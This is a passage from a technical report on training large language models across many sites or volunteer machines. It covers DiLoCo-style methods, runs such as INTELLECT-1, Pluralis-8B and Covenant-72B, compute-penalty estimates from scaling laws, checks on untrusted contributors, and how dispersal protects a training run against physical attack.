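Some of those pauses came from adding servers. The run began with four and gained new ones every few days. Each new server had to copy the weights and optimizer state from one that was already training. At first, Prime Intellect kept the other servers training during the copy, while the new server did no training that round and contributed an outer gradient of zero. This worked, but the new server's loss jumped slightly in its first steps. As a precaution, the engineers then paused the whole run for the 30 to 60 minutes each copy took.

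Departures were quicker to handle. Each server sent a signal every 2 seconds, and the software removed any server that sent none for 6 seconds. If a server failed during an exchange, the others repeated the exchange without it.

This procedure wasn't enough when 4 of 12 servers dropped out at once. Their sudden absence affected the stability of training, and the engineers went back to a checkpoint. Part of the problem may have been that averaging fewer outer gradients produces a longer step, in this case by about a fifth. Decoupled DiLoCo's averaging method now corrects for this. Of all the events in the run, this was the closest to the sudden loss of a site.

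It is hard to tell how much quality INTELLECT-1 lost by training this way, because Prime Intellect didn't train a synchronous model on the same data. The closest comparisons are two of Meta's models from 2023, which were also trained on 1 trillion tokens. On MMLU, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5%, between LLaMA-7B at 35.1% and LLaMA-13B at 46.9%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 72.3%, below both (78.2% and 81.1%). INTELLECT-1's data contained a lot of educational text, which could partly explain why it compared better on MMLU than on HellaSwag.

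Epoch AI scores INTELLECT-1 at about 98 on its index of overall capability, close to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came out around the same time and took a similar amount of computation to train. This is only weak evidence that training over the internet did not greatly reduce INTELLECT-1's capability, because INTELLECT-1 is a general model and Qwen2.5-Coder is a small one specialized in programming.

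### Pluralis and the divided model

In DiLoCo, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model, which rules out most individuals. Pluralis Research instead divides the model into pipeline stages, so someone can take part with a single consumer graphics card that holds a few layers. Many machines share each stage, so losing one machine doesn't stop the pipeline.

The obstacle is the size of the activations that pass between stages. In one model that uses 5,120 numbers per token, a text of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits of activations at each boundary, which would take over 3 seconds to send on a 200-megabit connection. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) shrinks them by up to 99% by restricting every layer's output to the same small set of directions, so that about 51 numbers can describe each token. The receiving machine can reconstruct the activations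 exactly, because anything outside those directions is a fixed part that both machines already hold. The restriction could limit what the model is able to learn, but Ramasinghe and colleagues report no such loss.

By late 2025, Pluralis had used this method to train an 8-billion-weight model and, on a volunteer network, a 7.5-billion-weight model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), another Pluralis paper, calls this kind of training "now well established", but the public run it cites is one of the company's own.

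The newest run, Pluralis-8B, lasted 40 days and ended on June 23, 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, using 3.1 × 10²² operations. The model had seven stages. Programs called trainers carried each piece of text through the pipeline, choosing one available machine per stage and sending more work to the faster ones. Every 20 steps, the machines in a stage averaged 5% of their weights in the background, so each weight was averaged every 400 steps.

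A machine that joined late had outdated weights, which would have pulled the average back toward an earlier stage of training. For its first 400 steps, it therefore received the averages without contributing to them. It then processed text for another 100 steps to warm up its optimizer before its weights were included in the average.

330 outside machines took part, about 60 at a time. Pluralis counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures, yet throughput stayed fairly steady at 170,000 tokens per second. Around step 40,000, a large group of contributors left at the same time. The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening, a better outcome than INTELLECT-1's.

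However, Pluralis's own machines stayed for the whole run. The company ran the first and last stages itself, with 8 and 16 machines, and kept four more in each of the other five stages. Only its machines combined the weights. The 24 machines in the first and last stages had 30% of the pooled computing power. If the other 20 were equally fast, Pluralis supplied more than half of the total.

*Agora* states that "no single party ever possesses the full weights." This is true of the contributors but not of Pluralis, which could assemble the model because it had machines in every stage and saved checkpoints from them.

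For each unit of theoretical computing power, Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model on a conventional cluster for the first 27,000 steps, and its loss was slightly lower than Pluralis-8B's. The reference model used the same compression and sparse averaging, so the gap measures only the harm from unreliable machines. A planner would also need a comparison with an ordinary model to see how much the compression harmed training.

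The run stopped after 60,000 of the 154,900 steps in its learning-rate schedule. The learning rate was still above 60% of its peak, so the final loss of 2.41 is probably higher than it would have been if the run had completed the schedule.

### Consilience and Covenant-72B

Nous Research chose a larger model for Consilience, with 40 billion weights. The participants, whom Nous approves in advance, exchange updates at every step but send only the most important part of each one. *Covenant-72B* describes the run as ongoing in March 2026 and reports test results for a checkpoint from the first phase, after 1.2 trillion tokens. The checkpoint scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing, while INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on the same version of the test with about a fifth of the computation. Unfinished models often do badly on such tests because developers save their best text for the end of training,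 but Consilience provides little reason to think that a 40-billion-weight model trained this way will match one trained conventionally.

Covenant AI has provided better evidence. It finished training a 72-billion-weight model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10²³ operations, and released it along with a chat version. Anyone with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs could take part, and at least 70 participants did during the run. They trained with SparseLoCo and exchanged updates every 30 inner steps. Each participant uploaded its update to commercial cloud storage, and the others downloaded it from there, so they didn't have to connect to one another directly.

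Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were training 94.5% of the time. *Covenant-72B* gives the bandwidth limits as 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. If these limits apply to a whole machine, they are too low for the 70-second communication time. Each compressed update is about 16 gigabits, so uploading one would take over two minutes at 110 megabits per second, and downloading 19 in 70 seconds would require more than 4 gigabits per second. The limits roughly match the timing if each of a machine's eight GPUs had its own allowance. A planner should therefore allow about eight times the stated bandwidth for each machine.

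Strangers can also submit useless or harmful updates. Covenant AI used a program called a validator to score them:

- It measured the model's loss on a small sample of text before and after applying an update. A good update lowers the loss.
- It repeated the test on text that the participant had been told to train on and on other text. If the update helped more with the other text, the participant had probably copied someone else's work, and its score became negative.
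- It ran quick checks on everyone, such as whether a participant's model was in step with the main one.

Each round, the software averaged up to 20 of the highest-scoring updates, and the participants earned rewards through a blockchain. The software also scaled down unusually large updates so that no single participant could dominate.

This system kept more participants than it needed so that a replacement was ready when one left. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and the model used updates from 16.9 of them. Almost a third of the submitted work was therefore wasted, which the 94.5% doesn't reflect. An owner who trusts its own machines wouldn't have to waste this work, though it might keep spare capacity for other reasons.

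Participation in the run was lower than planned, so the engineers extended the schedule by holding the learning rate steady for 13,500 inner steps. When the loss stopped improving late in training, they found that reducing the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly ahead of two models trained on conventional clusters. LLM360's K2, with 65 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, scored 65.5%, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, with 2 trillion tokens, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag the model scored 80.6%, behind K2 at 82.9% and LLaMA-2-70B at 84.3%. These results make a large loss of quality from training over the internet unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one. Covenant AI used different data from both models, and its final training phase included instructions, mathematics and code. LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023, and developers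 have since learned to get much more from the same amount of computation.

| Run | Weights | Operations | Machines at one time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 servers | Finished in November 2024 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 3 × 10²³ at the tested checkpoint | Not reported | Still going in March 2026 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ | Up to 20 contributing participants | Finished by March 2026 |
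| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10²² | About 60 contributors and 44 Pluralis machines | Stopped in June 2026 |

### From borrowed GPUs to an owner's sites

Covenant-72B is useful to a frontier developer mainly as evidence about the training method. The tests of DiLoCo and its variants described so far used models of up to about 15 billion weights. This run trained a model almost five times larger, over links that any large company could lease, and continued for a trillion tokens while participants joined and left.

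But results from servers with eight GPUs may not hold for sites with tens of thousands. Each Covenant participant processed about 390,000 tokens per inner step. Spread over 100,000 GPUs, that would be about four tokens each, far too few to use the hardware efficiently. An owner would need much larger batches inside each site, and none of these runs tested how well the outer step works with such batches. The largest run also used only about a thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4.

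These projects are less helpful as models of how to survive an attack. They borrowed GPUs from many owners, but each kept some essential part under central control, which left a single point of failure. INTELLECT-1's servers all reported to one master store. Covenant AI relied on its validator and a single company's cloud storage. Pluralis-8B could keep training after losing dozens of volunteers, but losing the eight machines in its first stage would have stopped it until Pluralis replaced them.

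### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming. A program scores each attempt, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts.

Most of this work needs very little communication. A machine that generates attempts has to receive the model's weights, but it sends back only text and scores and doesn't have to combine gradients with other machines. It also doesn't store optimizer state, so it can use a smaller GPU. If it fails, the project loses a few attempts and the other machines keep working.

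Generating text also takes more GPU time than training on it. Training requires more arithmetic per token, but a GPU can process a finished text all at once, while it has to generate a new one token by token and spends much of that time waiting for data from memory.

The remaining difficulty is that the weights change after every update. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines that generate attempts keep using a slightly old copy, often two to five updates behind, while the new one downloads. Their attempts are still useful because a few updates change the model only a little. A 32-billion-weight model at 16 bits takes about 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second, and the machines can keep generating attempts during that time.

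*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest decentralized run of this kind that Epoch AI knew of at the end of 2025. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, and reports that the result improved on it. More than 800 machines took part. Outside contributors generated attempts, trusted machines checked them, and a central group of trusted GPUs updated the weights. Relay servers then sent out the new weights in pieces, and each contributor verified that its copy was complete and correct before using it.

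Prime Intellect also discarded any problem on which all of the model's attempts got the same score, because identical scores gave no information about which approach was better. This required generating even more attempts for each update. Overall, the contributors used four times as much computation as the GPUs that did the training.

### Checking work from strangers

Contributors who earn rewards for attempts have a reason to cheat, for example by running a smaller, cheaper model. Prime Intellect's main defense was TOPLOC, which records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations every 32 tokens as a contributor's GPU generates text. A validator later runs the finished text through the correct model and checks that the fingerprints match. The validator can process all the tokens at once, so the check is up to 100 times faster than generating the text. Making the fingerprints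 slows the contributor by about 1%.

Other checks covered ways around this one:

| Possible cheat | Check |
|---|---|
| Write the text with a small model, then run it through the correct one to get valid fingerprints | Look for many tokens that the correct model would have been unlikely to choose |
| Stop early to save computation | Require each attempt to reach the maximum length or end where the model gave stopping a probability above 10% |
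| Pick only easy problems | Choose the problems with a formula based on the contributor's address, the training step and its earlier submissions, then repeat the calculation |
| Submit impossible scores or broken files | Check that values are within a set range and that the training software can read the file |

The validator doesn't need to inspect every attempt, because contributors can't predict which ones it will choose and they lose money if it catches them cheating. One weakness is that contributors' machines also ran the tests on the model's programs, so a false score within the allowed range would pass the last check. A careful operator would rerun some of those tests too.

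Pretraining has no check that takes as little computation. Confirming an outer gradient exactly would require repeating all the inner steps that produced it. Covenant AI's validator instead measures whether an update seems to help, which is good at catching lazy participants but could miss a subtle change that barely affects the loss on ordinary text.

### INTELLECT-3 and the central trainer

Prime Intellect went back to a centralized setup for INTELLECT-3, a larger project that combined fine-tuning with asynchronous reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports the change without giving a reason, but convenience is a likely one. A company that can get enough GPUs in one cluster doesn't have to send weights across the internet or check strangers' work. Epoch AI makes a similar argument about frontier developers, who have little reason to train over the internet because they can afford more efficient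 data centers.

Those developers could still use INTELLECT-2's division of labor across their own sites. At its four-to-one ratio, about 80% of the computation, which generates attempts, could run at sites with modest connections, and losing one of those sites would only reduce the number of attempts. If the other 20%, which updates the weights, were all at one site, an attack there could still halt training. But recovery should be easier than in ordinary training because every site that generates attempts already has a recent copy of the weights. If the owner also stores the optimizer state elsewhere and keeps enough suitable GPUs at a second site, training can resume there.

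## Adding up the efficiency cost

Spreading training across data centers can reduce efficiency in four separate ways, and published "efficiency" figures usually cover just one. Covenant AI's 94.5%, for example, excludes the work its software discarded.

### Waiting, extra computation, failures and money

Chips are idle while they wait for data from another site. Epoch AI's fiber design limits this waiting to 5%. Low-communication training makes chips wait less often, and Prime Intellect reported that its chips were busy 90% to 95% of the time in a 2024 DiLoCo run across two continents. But how busy the chips are still depends on the link's bandwidth. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated plain DiLoCo on a model of Llama 3's size, with 26-second steps and synchronization every 100 steps (H = 100). At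 2 gigabits per second, the chips were busy only half the time. Getting to 95% took 34 gigabits per second, about a tenth of what synchronous training needed.

The compute penalty is the amount of computation a dispersed run needs to reach a given model quality, divided by the amount a single-site run needs. It's the hardest loss to notice, because the chips can stay busy while the learners' work partly cancels out. Synchronous training has a penalty of 1 unless dispersal forces the owner to use larger batches.

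Failures lower goodput on a single campus too, so only the difference between the two setups counts toward the cost of dispersal.

Extra capital and engineering add to the price of a training run but not to its length. The fiber network in Epoch AI's design adds less than 2% to the price of the buildings and racks. Tom's Hardware reports that Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, switching chips and optical links to connect distant clusters, and that software matters more as clusters spread out. An owner that wants to finish on time even if it loses one of eight sites needs about 14% more chips than the run requires.

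The first three combine into one formula:

effective compute = total compute × share of time not waiting × goodput / compute penalty

Total compute here means what the same chips would deliver on one campus if nothing failed. Suppose that is 10²⁷ operations. If the chips wait 5% of the time, goodput is 90% and the penalty is 1.2, the effective compute is 10²⁷ × 0.95 × 0.9 / 1.2, or about 7.1 × 10²⁶. The owner would get the same model from a perfect single-site run with 29% less computation. (Some companies' goodput figures already include waiting for the network, in which case the planner should leave out the waiting term.)

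It's easy to mistake one of these terms for the total efficiency cost. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training* gives 88% as the system's "training efficiency", but that figure is simulated goodput and doesn't include any compute penalty. Import AI (2025) quotes a claim that DiLoCoX, a variant of DiLoCo, trains 357 times faster than ordinary synchronization. That speedup comes from reduced waiting on a 1-gigabit-per-second link, which is too slow for ordinary synchronization to be practical with a 107-billion-weight model.

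### Google's scaling laws for DiLoCo

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the loss of a larger one. Charles and colleagues, at Google, fitted such laws to DiLoCo and to synchronous data-parallel training. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with one, two, four or eight learners and H = 30. Every model except the smallest was trained on 20 tokens of text per weight. They searched for the best learning rates and batch size for every combination, which makes these comparisons fairer than most. They then used the laws to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights, which they trained with up to four learners.

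The first five columns of losses in the table are theirs. The last two columns convert the eight-learner results into compute penalties.

| Weights | Data-parallel | 1 learner | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners | Penalty for 8, against data-parallel | Penalty for 8, against 1 learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 | 2.23 | 2.27 |
| 180 million | 2.950 | 2.943 | 2.957 | 2.981 | 3.019 | 1.62 | 1.71 |
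| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 | 1.42 | 1.52 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | 2.451 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | Not tested | | |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | Not tested | | |

The conversion works as follows. For data-parallel training, Charles and colleagues fitted

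L = 18.129 × N^(−0.0953)

where L is the loss and N the number of weights. Because the text grows in proportion to the model, the computation grows with N². The loss therefore falls with the computation raised to the power 0.0477, which is very slow. Lowering it by 1% takes about 23% more computation. Eight learners at 2.4 billion weights had a loss 1.1% above data-parallel training, which sounds negligible but corresponds to a penalty of 1.25.

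With eight learners, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than that of data-parallel training at 35 million weights, and the gap shrank steadily to 1.1% at 2.4 billion. With two learners the gap disappeared, and DiLoCo's loss was slightly lower from 2.4 billion weights upward. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo scales better than data-parallel training.

The fitted laws go further than the measurements. For eight learners the law is

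L = 21.051 × N^(−0.1018)

This curve starts higher and falls faster than the data-parallel curve, so the two cross at around 10 billion weights, beyond which eight learners should have no penalty. The study has no eight-learner run at that size. The equivalent curve for four learners crosses at around 4 billion weights, which can be checked against the study's larger runs. Four learners were still behind data-parallel training at that size, and the gap had stopped narrowing. It was 0.26% at 2.4 billion weights, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion.

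This isn't strong evidence of a permanent gap either, since the researchers didn't tune the two largest models separately. But it shows the limits of the fitted curves. For the 10-billion-weight data-parallel model, the law predicts a loss of 2.02, but the actual loss was 2.09. Charles and colleagues reasonably call predictions within a few percent accurate, but this 3.5% error is twelve times the difference between the methods at that size.

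Between 4 and 10 billion weights, the data-parallel loss fell more slowly than the law predicts, so lowering it by 1% took about 34% more computation instead of the predicted 23%. If this continues, even a small, steady percentage gap in loss will mean a larger computing penalty as models grow.

### Where the figure of 1.5 comes from

Epoch AI cites the same results for its estimate that using eight learners instead of one is like cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. It adds that, "naively", 10,000 learners would need six times as much computation as centralized training. These estimates may seem to contradict the finding that DiLoCo scales better than the ordinary method.

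Charles and colleagues mostly examine the effect of growing the model with a fixed number of learners, while Epoch AI examines the effect of adding learners to a model of fixed size. The table is just as clear on the second effect, since eight learners did worse than one at every model size.

The two analyses also use different baselines. Charles and colleagues compare against data-parallel training, while Epoch AI compares against DiLoCo with one learner, which saves no communication but still applies the outer step every 30 steps. The momentum this adds made one-learner DiLoCo slightly better than data-parallel training at every model size, so using it as the baseline makes the penalty for eight learners larger. Epoch's baseline is probably better for an owner deciding whether to spread training across sites, because a single campus could also use the outer step. At 2.4 billion weights,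 that would save the campus roughly 8% of its computation.

Epoch AI doesn't show how it got 1.5. The figure matches the table at 550 million weights, while the largest model tested with eight learners gives 1.36. Charles and colleagues also fitted one formula to all the DiLoCo runs together:

L = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

where M is the number of learners. By this formula, eight learners need 1.6 times the computation of one. However, it gives that answer for a model of any size, because a formula of this shape can't represent a gap that narrows as models grow. The researchers found that a formula in which the two effects interact predicted the 2.4-billion-weight results better. They leave the right form as an open problem.

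The first DiLoCo experiment provides a rough cross-check. Training a single learner for eight times as many steps improved its perplexity from 16.23 to 14.72. Eight learners using the same total computation reached 15.02, about four-fifths of that improvement when measured in loss. If loss falls by the same amount with each doubling of computation, a single learner would have needed 5.2 times its original steps to reach 15.02. The eight learners used eight times the original computation, so the penalty is again about 1.5.

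A comment in the forum thread *INTELLECT-1 Release* argues that this experiment can't show how well eight learners use their computation. The switch to DiLoCo came at step 24,000, and even the single learner's perplexity kept rising until step 29,000. By step 32,000, the eight learners had used as much computation as the single learner used in its whole run, but their perplexity had barely begun to fall. This is a good objection to comparing the two at the smaller budget, but the cross-check above uses the larger budget, where all the models had long recovered. However, the cross-check's starting point of 16.23 comes from the short run.

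### The evidence for a smaller penalty

Newer versions of the method may well have a penalty below 1.5. In the seven comparisons of final models in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, training with eight learners averaged only 0.1 points below data-parallel training on text tests. The data-parallel models in that paper improved by 8 to 9 points when they trained on 14 to 50 times as much text. At that rate, a penalty of 1.5 should have lowered scores by about a point. Individual scores moved by half a point or more in either direction, so the tests can't rule out a penalty of 1.1 or 1.2, but 1.5 looks too high for those runs.

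Batch size also favors DiLoCo. Charles and colleagues let each method use its own best batch size, and data-parallel training did best with small batches. Their fitted laws predict that, at 10 billion weights, the best batch for DiLoCo with eight learners is between four and five times as large as for data-parallel training. When they raised the batch beyond its best size, the data-parallel loss rose quickly and eventually exceeded the loss with eight learners. A project with millions of chips has to use very large batches wherever the chips are, so it may already be incurring part of the penalty that the table attributes to DiLoCo.

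Charles and colleagues repeated some runs with more training text, up to 320 tokens per weight. The methods kept roughly the same positions, although these runs had at most four learners.

However, H = 30 is a fairly short interval. In the same study, longer intervals led to higher losses, except that H = 1 did worst of all. The increase was smaller for larger models.

### Extrapolating to 10,000 learners

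Epoch AI's factor of 6 follows from multiplying the penalty by 1.5 each time the number of learners rises eightfold. Going from one learner to 10,000 takes 4.43 eightfold increases, and 1.5 to the power of 4.43 is about 6. The joint formula above gives almost 9.

Both figures extrapolate from measurements of one to eight learners by a factor of more than a thousand. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* reports the widest test since then, with up to 128 learners and models of 178 million and 512 million weights. Every low-communication method in the test did worse relative to data-parallel training as learners were added. Plain DiLoCo trailed IsoLoCo, the variant that rescales the outer gradients, by less with the larger model.

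The real penalty for thousands of learners could easily be worse than 6. In Sarfi and colleagues' experiments, each doubling from 8 to 32 learners reduced DiLoCo's efficiency about as much as Epoch AI's whole step from one learner to eight, by the same conversion as in the table. They used a longer interval (H = 50) and may have tuned the runs less carefully for each number of learners, but the difference shows how sensitive this kind of penalty is to the setup.

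None of this matters much to an owner with a few large sites. The factor of 6 applies to a volunteer network in which thousands of machines each hold a full copy of the model. With one learner per site, an owner can stay within the range of one to eight learners that Google measured.

### Two sites 9,000 miles apart

In November 2026 the company Core Automation reported training a 32-billion-parameter model across two sites 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart. By its own account, the company got slightly better results than standard training does with the same amount of computation, which would make the compute penalty slightly less than 1.

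The claim is plausible, because two learners also slightly outperformed standard training in Google's runs with 4 billion and 10 billion weights. Distance is less of an obstacle than it sounds, since a signal takes only about 73 milliseconds to travel 14,500 km of fiber. The important question is whether the standard run had equally good settings. In Google's runs, adding the outer step to a single learner helped about as much as using two learners, so a slight win over standard training may not come from dispersal.

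A successful run with two sites is also weak evidence that eight will work as well. At 2.4 billion weights, DiLoCo was 0.1% ahead of data-parallel training when it used two learners and 1.1% behind when it used eight.

### The bill for eight equal sites

Consider a project with eight equal sites and one learner at each. It can link the sites with fast fiber and train synchronously, which makes every step 5% longer. Or it can use low-communication training and overlap the exchanges with computation, so that the chips are rarely idle. The compute penalty might then be 1 or 1.5.

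The table gives effective compute in units of one perfect site, so the ideal is 8. The first results column uses 93% goodput throughout, the figure Google achieved with Gemini 2.5. The other two use goodput from Google's simulations of one synchronous run and eight decoupled learners, with 300,000 chips in the second column and 1.2 million in the third.

| Case | Time not waiting | Compute penalty | Same goodput (93%) | 300,000 chips (80% and 96%) | 1.2 million chips (58% and 88%) |
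|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the chips on one campus, synchronous | 100% | 1 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Eight sites, fast fiber | 95% | 1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| Eight sites, low-communication | 100% | 1 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Eight sites, low-communication | 100% | 1.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

If goodput is equal, the project loses the equivalent of about a third of a site with fast fiber and two and a half sites with a penalty of 1.5. A run that would take 100 days on one campus would take 105 days over fast fiber and 150 days with the penalty.

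The buildings and racks in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design cost about $240 billion, or $30 billion for each of eight sites. Waiting on fast fiber wastes about $11 billion worth of that hardware, and the network itself costs perhaps $4 billion with transceivers. Low-communication training with a compute penalty of 1.5 wastes $80 billion worth of hardware. On these figures, it is cheaper only if its penalty is below about 1.07. Saving on cables is therefore a poor reason for a very large project to accept lower quality, though avoiding the years it might take to get permits and lay the cables could be a good one.

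Frequent failures can reverse this result. At the simulated failure rate for 300,000 chips, low-communication training outperforms training over fast fiber as long as its penalty is below 1.26. With 1.2 million chips, that threshold rises to almost 1.6. However, Google's simulation used pessimistic assumptions about failures, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

The gain in goodput comes from dividing the chips into separate learners, not from placing them far apart. An owner could divide the chips on a single campus into eight learners and get the same protection from failures, with the same penalty. If a project would use decoupled learners anyway, moving them to separate sites reduces efficiency very little. The added costs are mostly for capital and engineering.

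The owner can also reduce the number of learners while keeping all eight sites. For example, the project could group the sites into two regions of four, train synchronously over fiber within each region, and use DiLoCo between them. It would then have two learners, for which Google measured no penalty at 10 billion weights. With 5% waiting and 93% goodput, the effective compute would be 7.1, the same as with fast fiber everywhere, but the owner wouldn't need a fast link between the regions. Four learners would be an intermediate choice, and at 10 billion weights they needed roughly 6% to 9% more computation than data-parallel training.

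Tuning the outer learning rate adds to the engineering cost. Charles and colleagues tried five outer learning rates for every combination of the other settings, which multiplied the number of test runs by five. They found that the best rate depended on the number of learners and on H, but hardly at all on model size once the model had at least 335 million weights. An owner can therefore limit the added cost by searching for the best rate with small models, which take less compute to train.

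### How far the tests are from a frontier run

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the newest frontier models have probably used more. The best-controlled tests of DiLoCo used a tiny fraction of that compute.

| Run | Learners | Operations | Grok 4 used | Matched synchronous run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, 2.4 billion weights | 8 | 7 × 10²⁰ | 700,000 times more | Yes, fully tuned |
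| Charles and colleagues, 10 billion weights | 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 40,000 times more | Yes, with predicted settings |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 5 billion weights | 8 | 3 × 10²² | 17,000 times more | Yes |
| Covenant-72B | About 17 | 5 × 10²³ | 1,000 times more | No |

The largest run in the table has no proper baseline, which is unfortunate for planners. DiLoCoX doesn't fill this gap, because it trained the 107-billion-weight model only partway, on machines with artificially slowed connections. A partial run can't show how good the finished model would have been.

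Extrapolating from small models doesn't give a reliable estimate of the efficiency loss either. Epoch AI's design has 4 trillion active weights. If the separate laws for eight learners and for data-parallel training both held at that size, data-parallel training would need 2.3 times as much computation as DiLoCo to reach the same loss. The joint formula, which comes from the same paper and also fits its small models well, gives the opposite answer, with eight learners needing 1.6 times as much computation as one. The first figure is too unreliable to plan on, but the second isn't a safe upper limit, because Acker and colleagues found with a small model that poor settings can reduce efficiency by much more.

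In the tests, two learners seem to lose almost no efficiency. Eight lose some with the original method and perhaps very little with the decoupled one. No one has yet seen the penalty grow as models get larger. If a plan depends on eight learners, it would be prudent to allow for a penalty between 1 and 1.5 until someone measures it closer to full scale.

Making that measurement with a 100-billion-weight model trained on 2 trillion tokens would use about 0.005% of the computation in Epoch AI's 100-day run. It requires training the model twice, once with eight learners and once synchronously. Each run would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a hundred times more than the largest run by Charles and colleagues.

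## Checking whether a physical attack could still stop the run

The case for dispersing a run as protection against attack rests on four premises:

1. The run doesn't need any one site.
2. The sites that survive an attack can finish the run.
3. The attacker can't reach enough sites to prevent that.
4. The sites share nothing whose failure would stop them all.

If all four premises are true, a physical attack can slow the run but not stop it. If any is false, the owner may have paid for many buildings and still have a single point of failure. How many sites are "enough" depends on the owner's deadline. An owner who can accept doubling the remaining time can lose half the computing power, while one with a fixed deadline and no spare chips can't lose any. A planner should therefore decide the longest acceptable delay before testing the premises.

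### Whether the run needs any one site

Data parallelism puts a full copy of the model at every site, but to keep training, a site also needs the optimizer state, its share of the training text, the software, and the passwords that let engineers restart it. A site that reads its text from storage on another campus will stop training if that campus goes offline.

The effect of losing a site also depends on how the sites are grouped. If the owner combines eight sites into two learners to save on fiber, losing one site halts half the run instead of an eighth until the software drops the missing chips. The delay is minor if regrouping takes minutes, but serious if the engineers have never tried it.

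The most convincing test is for the owner to deliberately disconnect one whole site at a time during a small rehearsal run. This might well expose dependencies that nobody had put on a diagram, such as a login server that every site uses. Engineers call this approach chaos engineering, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* applied it to language models on a smaller scale by simulating random chip failures.

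### Whether the surviving sites can finish

Suppose a 100-day run uses eight equal sites, and a strike destroys one of them after 50 days. The table compares three ways of training, assuming each training step takes 5 seconds.

| | Synchronous, restarting from a checkpoint | Synchronous, dropping the lost copy | Decoupled DiLoCo, one learner per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption at the other seven sites | About 10 minutes | About 3 minutes | None |
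| Work lost | Up to 30 minutes of the whole run | One step | Up to 2 minutes of one site's work |
| Time left after the strike | 57 days | 57 days | 57 days |

The figures for interruptions in synchronous training come from Meta and are for about 100,000 GPUs. The 30 minutes assumes the owner saves a checkpoint every half hour, and the 2 minutes is the time between merges of the same fragment (24 steps). Seven sites need 8/7 as long as eight to do the same work, so the remaining 50 days become 57.

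The choice of training method changes the finishing time by at most 40 minutes, which is tiny compared with the extra week. For an owner worried only about losing a site, synchronous training with good recovery software is therefore nearly as safe as Decoupled DiLoCo. The methods differ much more when an attack damages the cables.

The first 50 days of work survive in all three cases, but a single-site project would also keep its progress if it regularly copied its checkpoints to another city. It would have nowhere to continue the run, though. Dispersal adds working chips that are already connected and running the right software.

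Those chips have to remain available for training. Many owners will also use their sites to run finished models for customers. If an attack disables one site and the owner moves its customers to the surviving sites, the run may slow down by much more than an eighth.

### When one site is much larger than the others

Counting sites can be misleading if they differ in size. A better measure is the effective number of sites:

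effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first site's share of the run's computing power, s₂ the second's, and so on. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is.

Two projects with eight sites each can have different effective numbers of sites. If every site has an eighth of the computing power, the squared shares add up to 8 × 1/64 = 1/8, so the effective number is 8. If one site has half the computing power and the other seven split the rest equally, those seven have a fourteenth each. The squared shares then add up to 1/4 + 7 × 1/196 = 2/7, so the effective number is only 3.5.

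The measure reflects how much computing power a project would lose on average if an accident destroyed the site of a randomly chosen chip. The second project would lose 2/7 of its computing power, as much as a project with 3.5 equal sites would.

An attacker would presumably start with the largest site rather than choose at random. The table shows how long each project would take to finish its last 50 days of work if it lost its largest sites first.

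| Sites destroyed | Eight equal sites | One site with half the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 days | 50 days |
| 1 | 57 days | 100 days |
| 2 | 67 days | 117 days |
| 4 | 100 days | 175 days |
| 6 | 200 days | 350 days |
| 7 | 400 days | 700 days |

One strike on the unequal project's largest site does as much damage as four strikes on the equal project. An effective number of 3.5 therefore overstates how well the unequal project would withstand a deliberate attack, since losing its largest site would do as much damage as losing one of two equal sites. A planner should look at the largest site's share as well as the effective number.

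Epoch AI's 23-site design does well on both measures. Its sites range from 300 to 800 megawatts, so the largest has about 8% of the total power. Losing it would make the rest of the run take about 9% longer. The effective number of sites is at least 18 if every plant counts separately, and somewhat lower if each neighboring pair counts as one.

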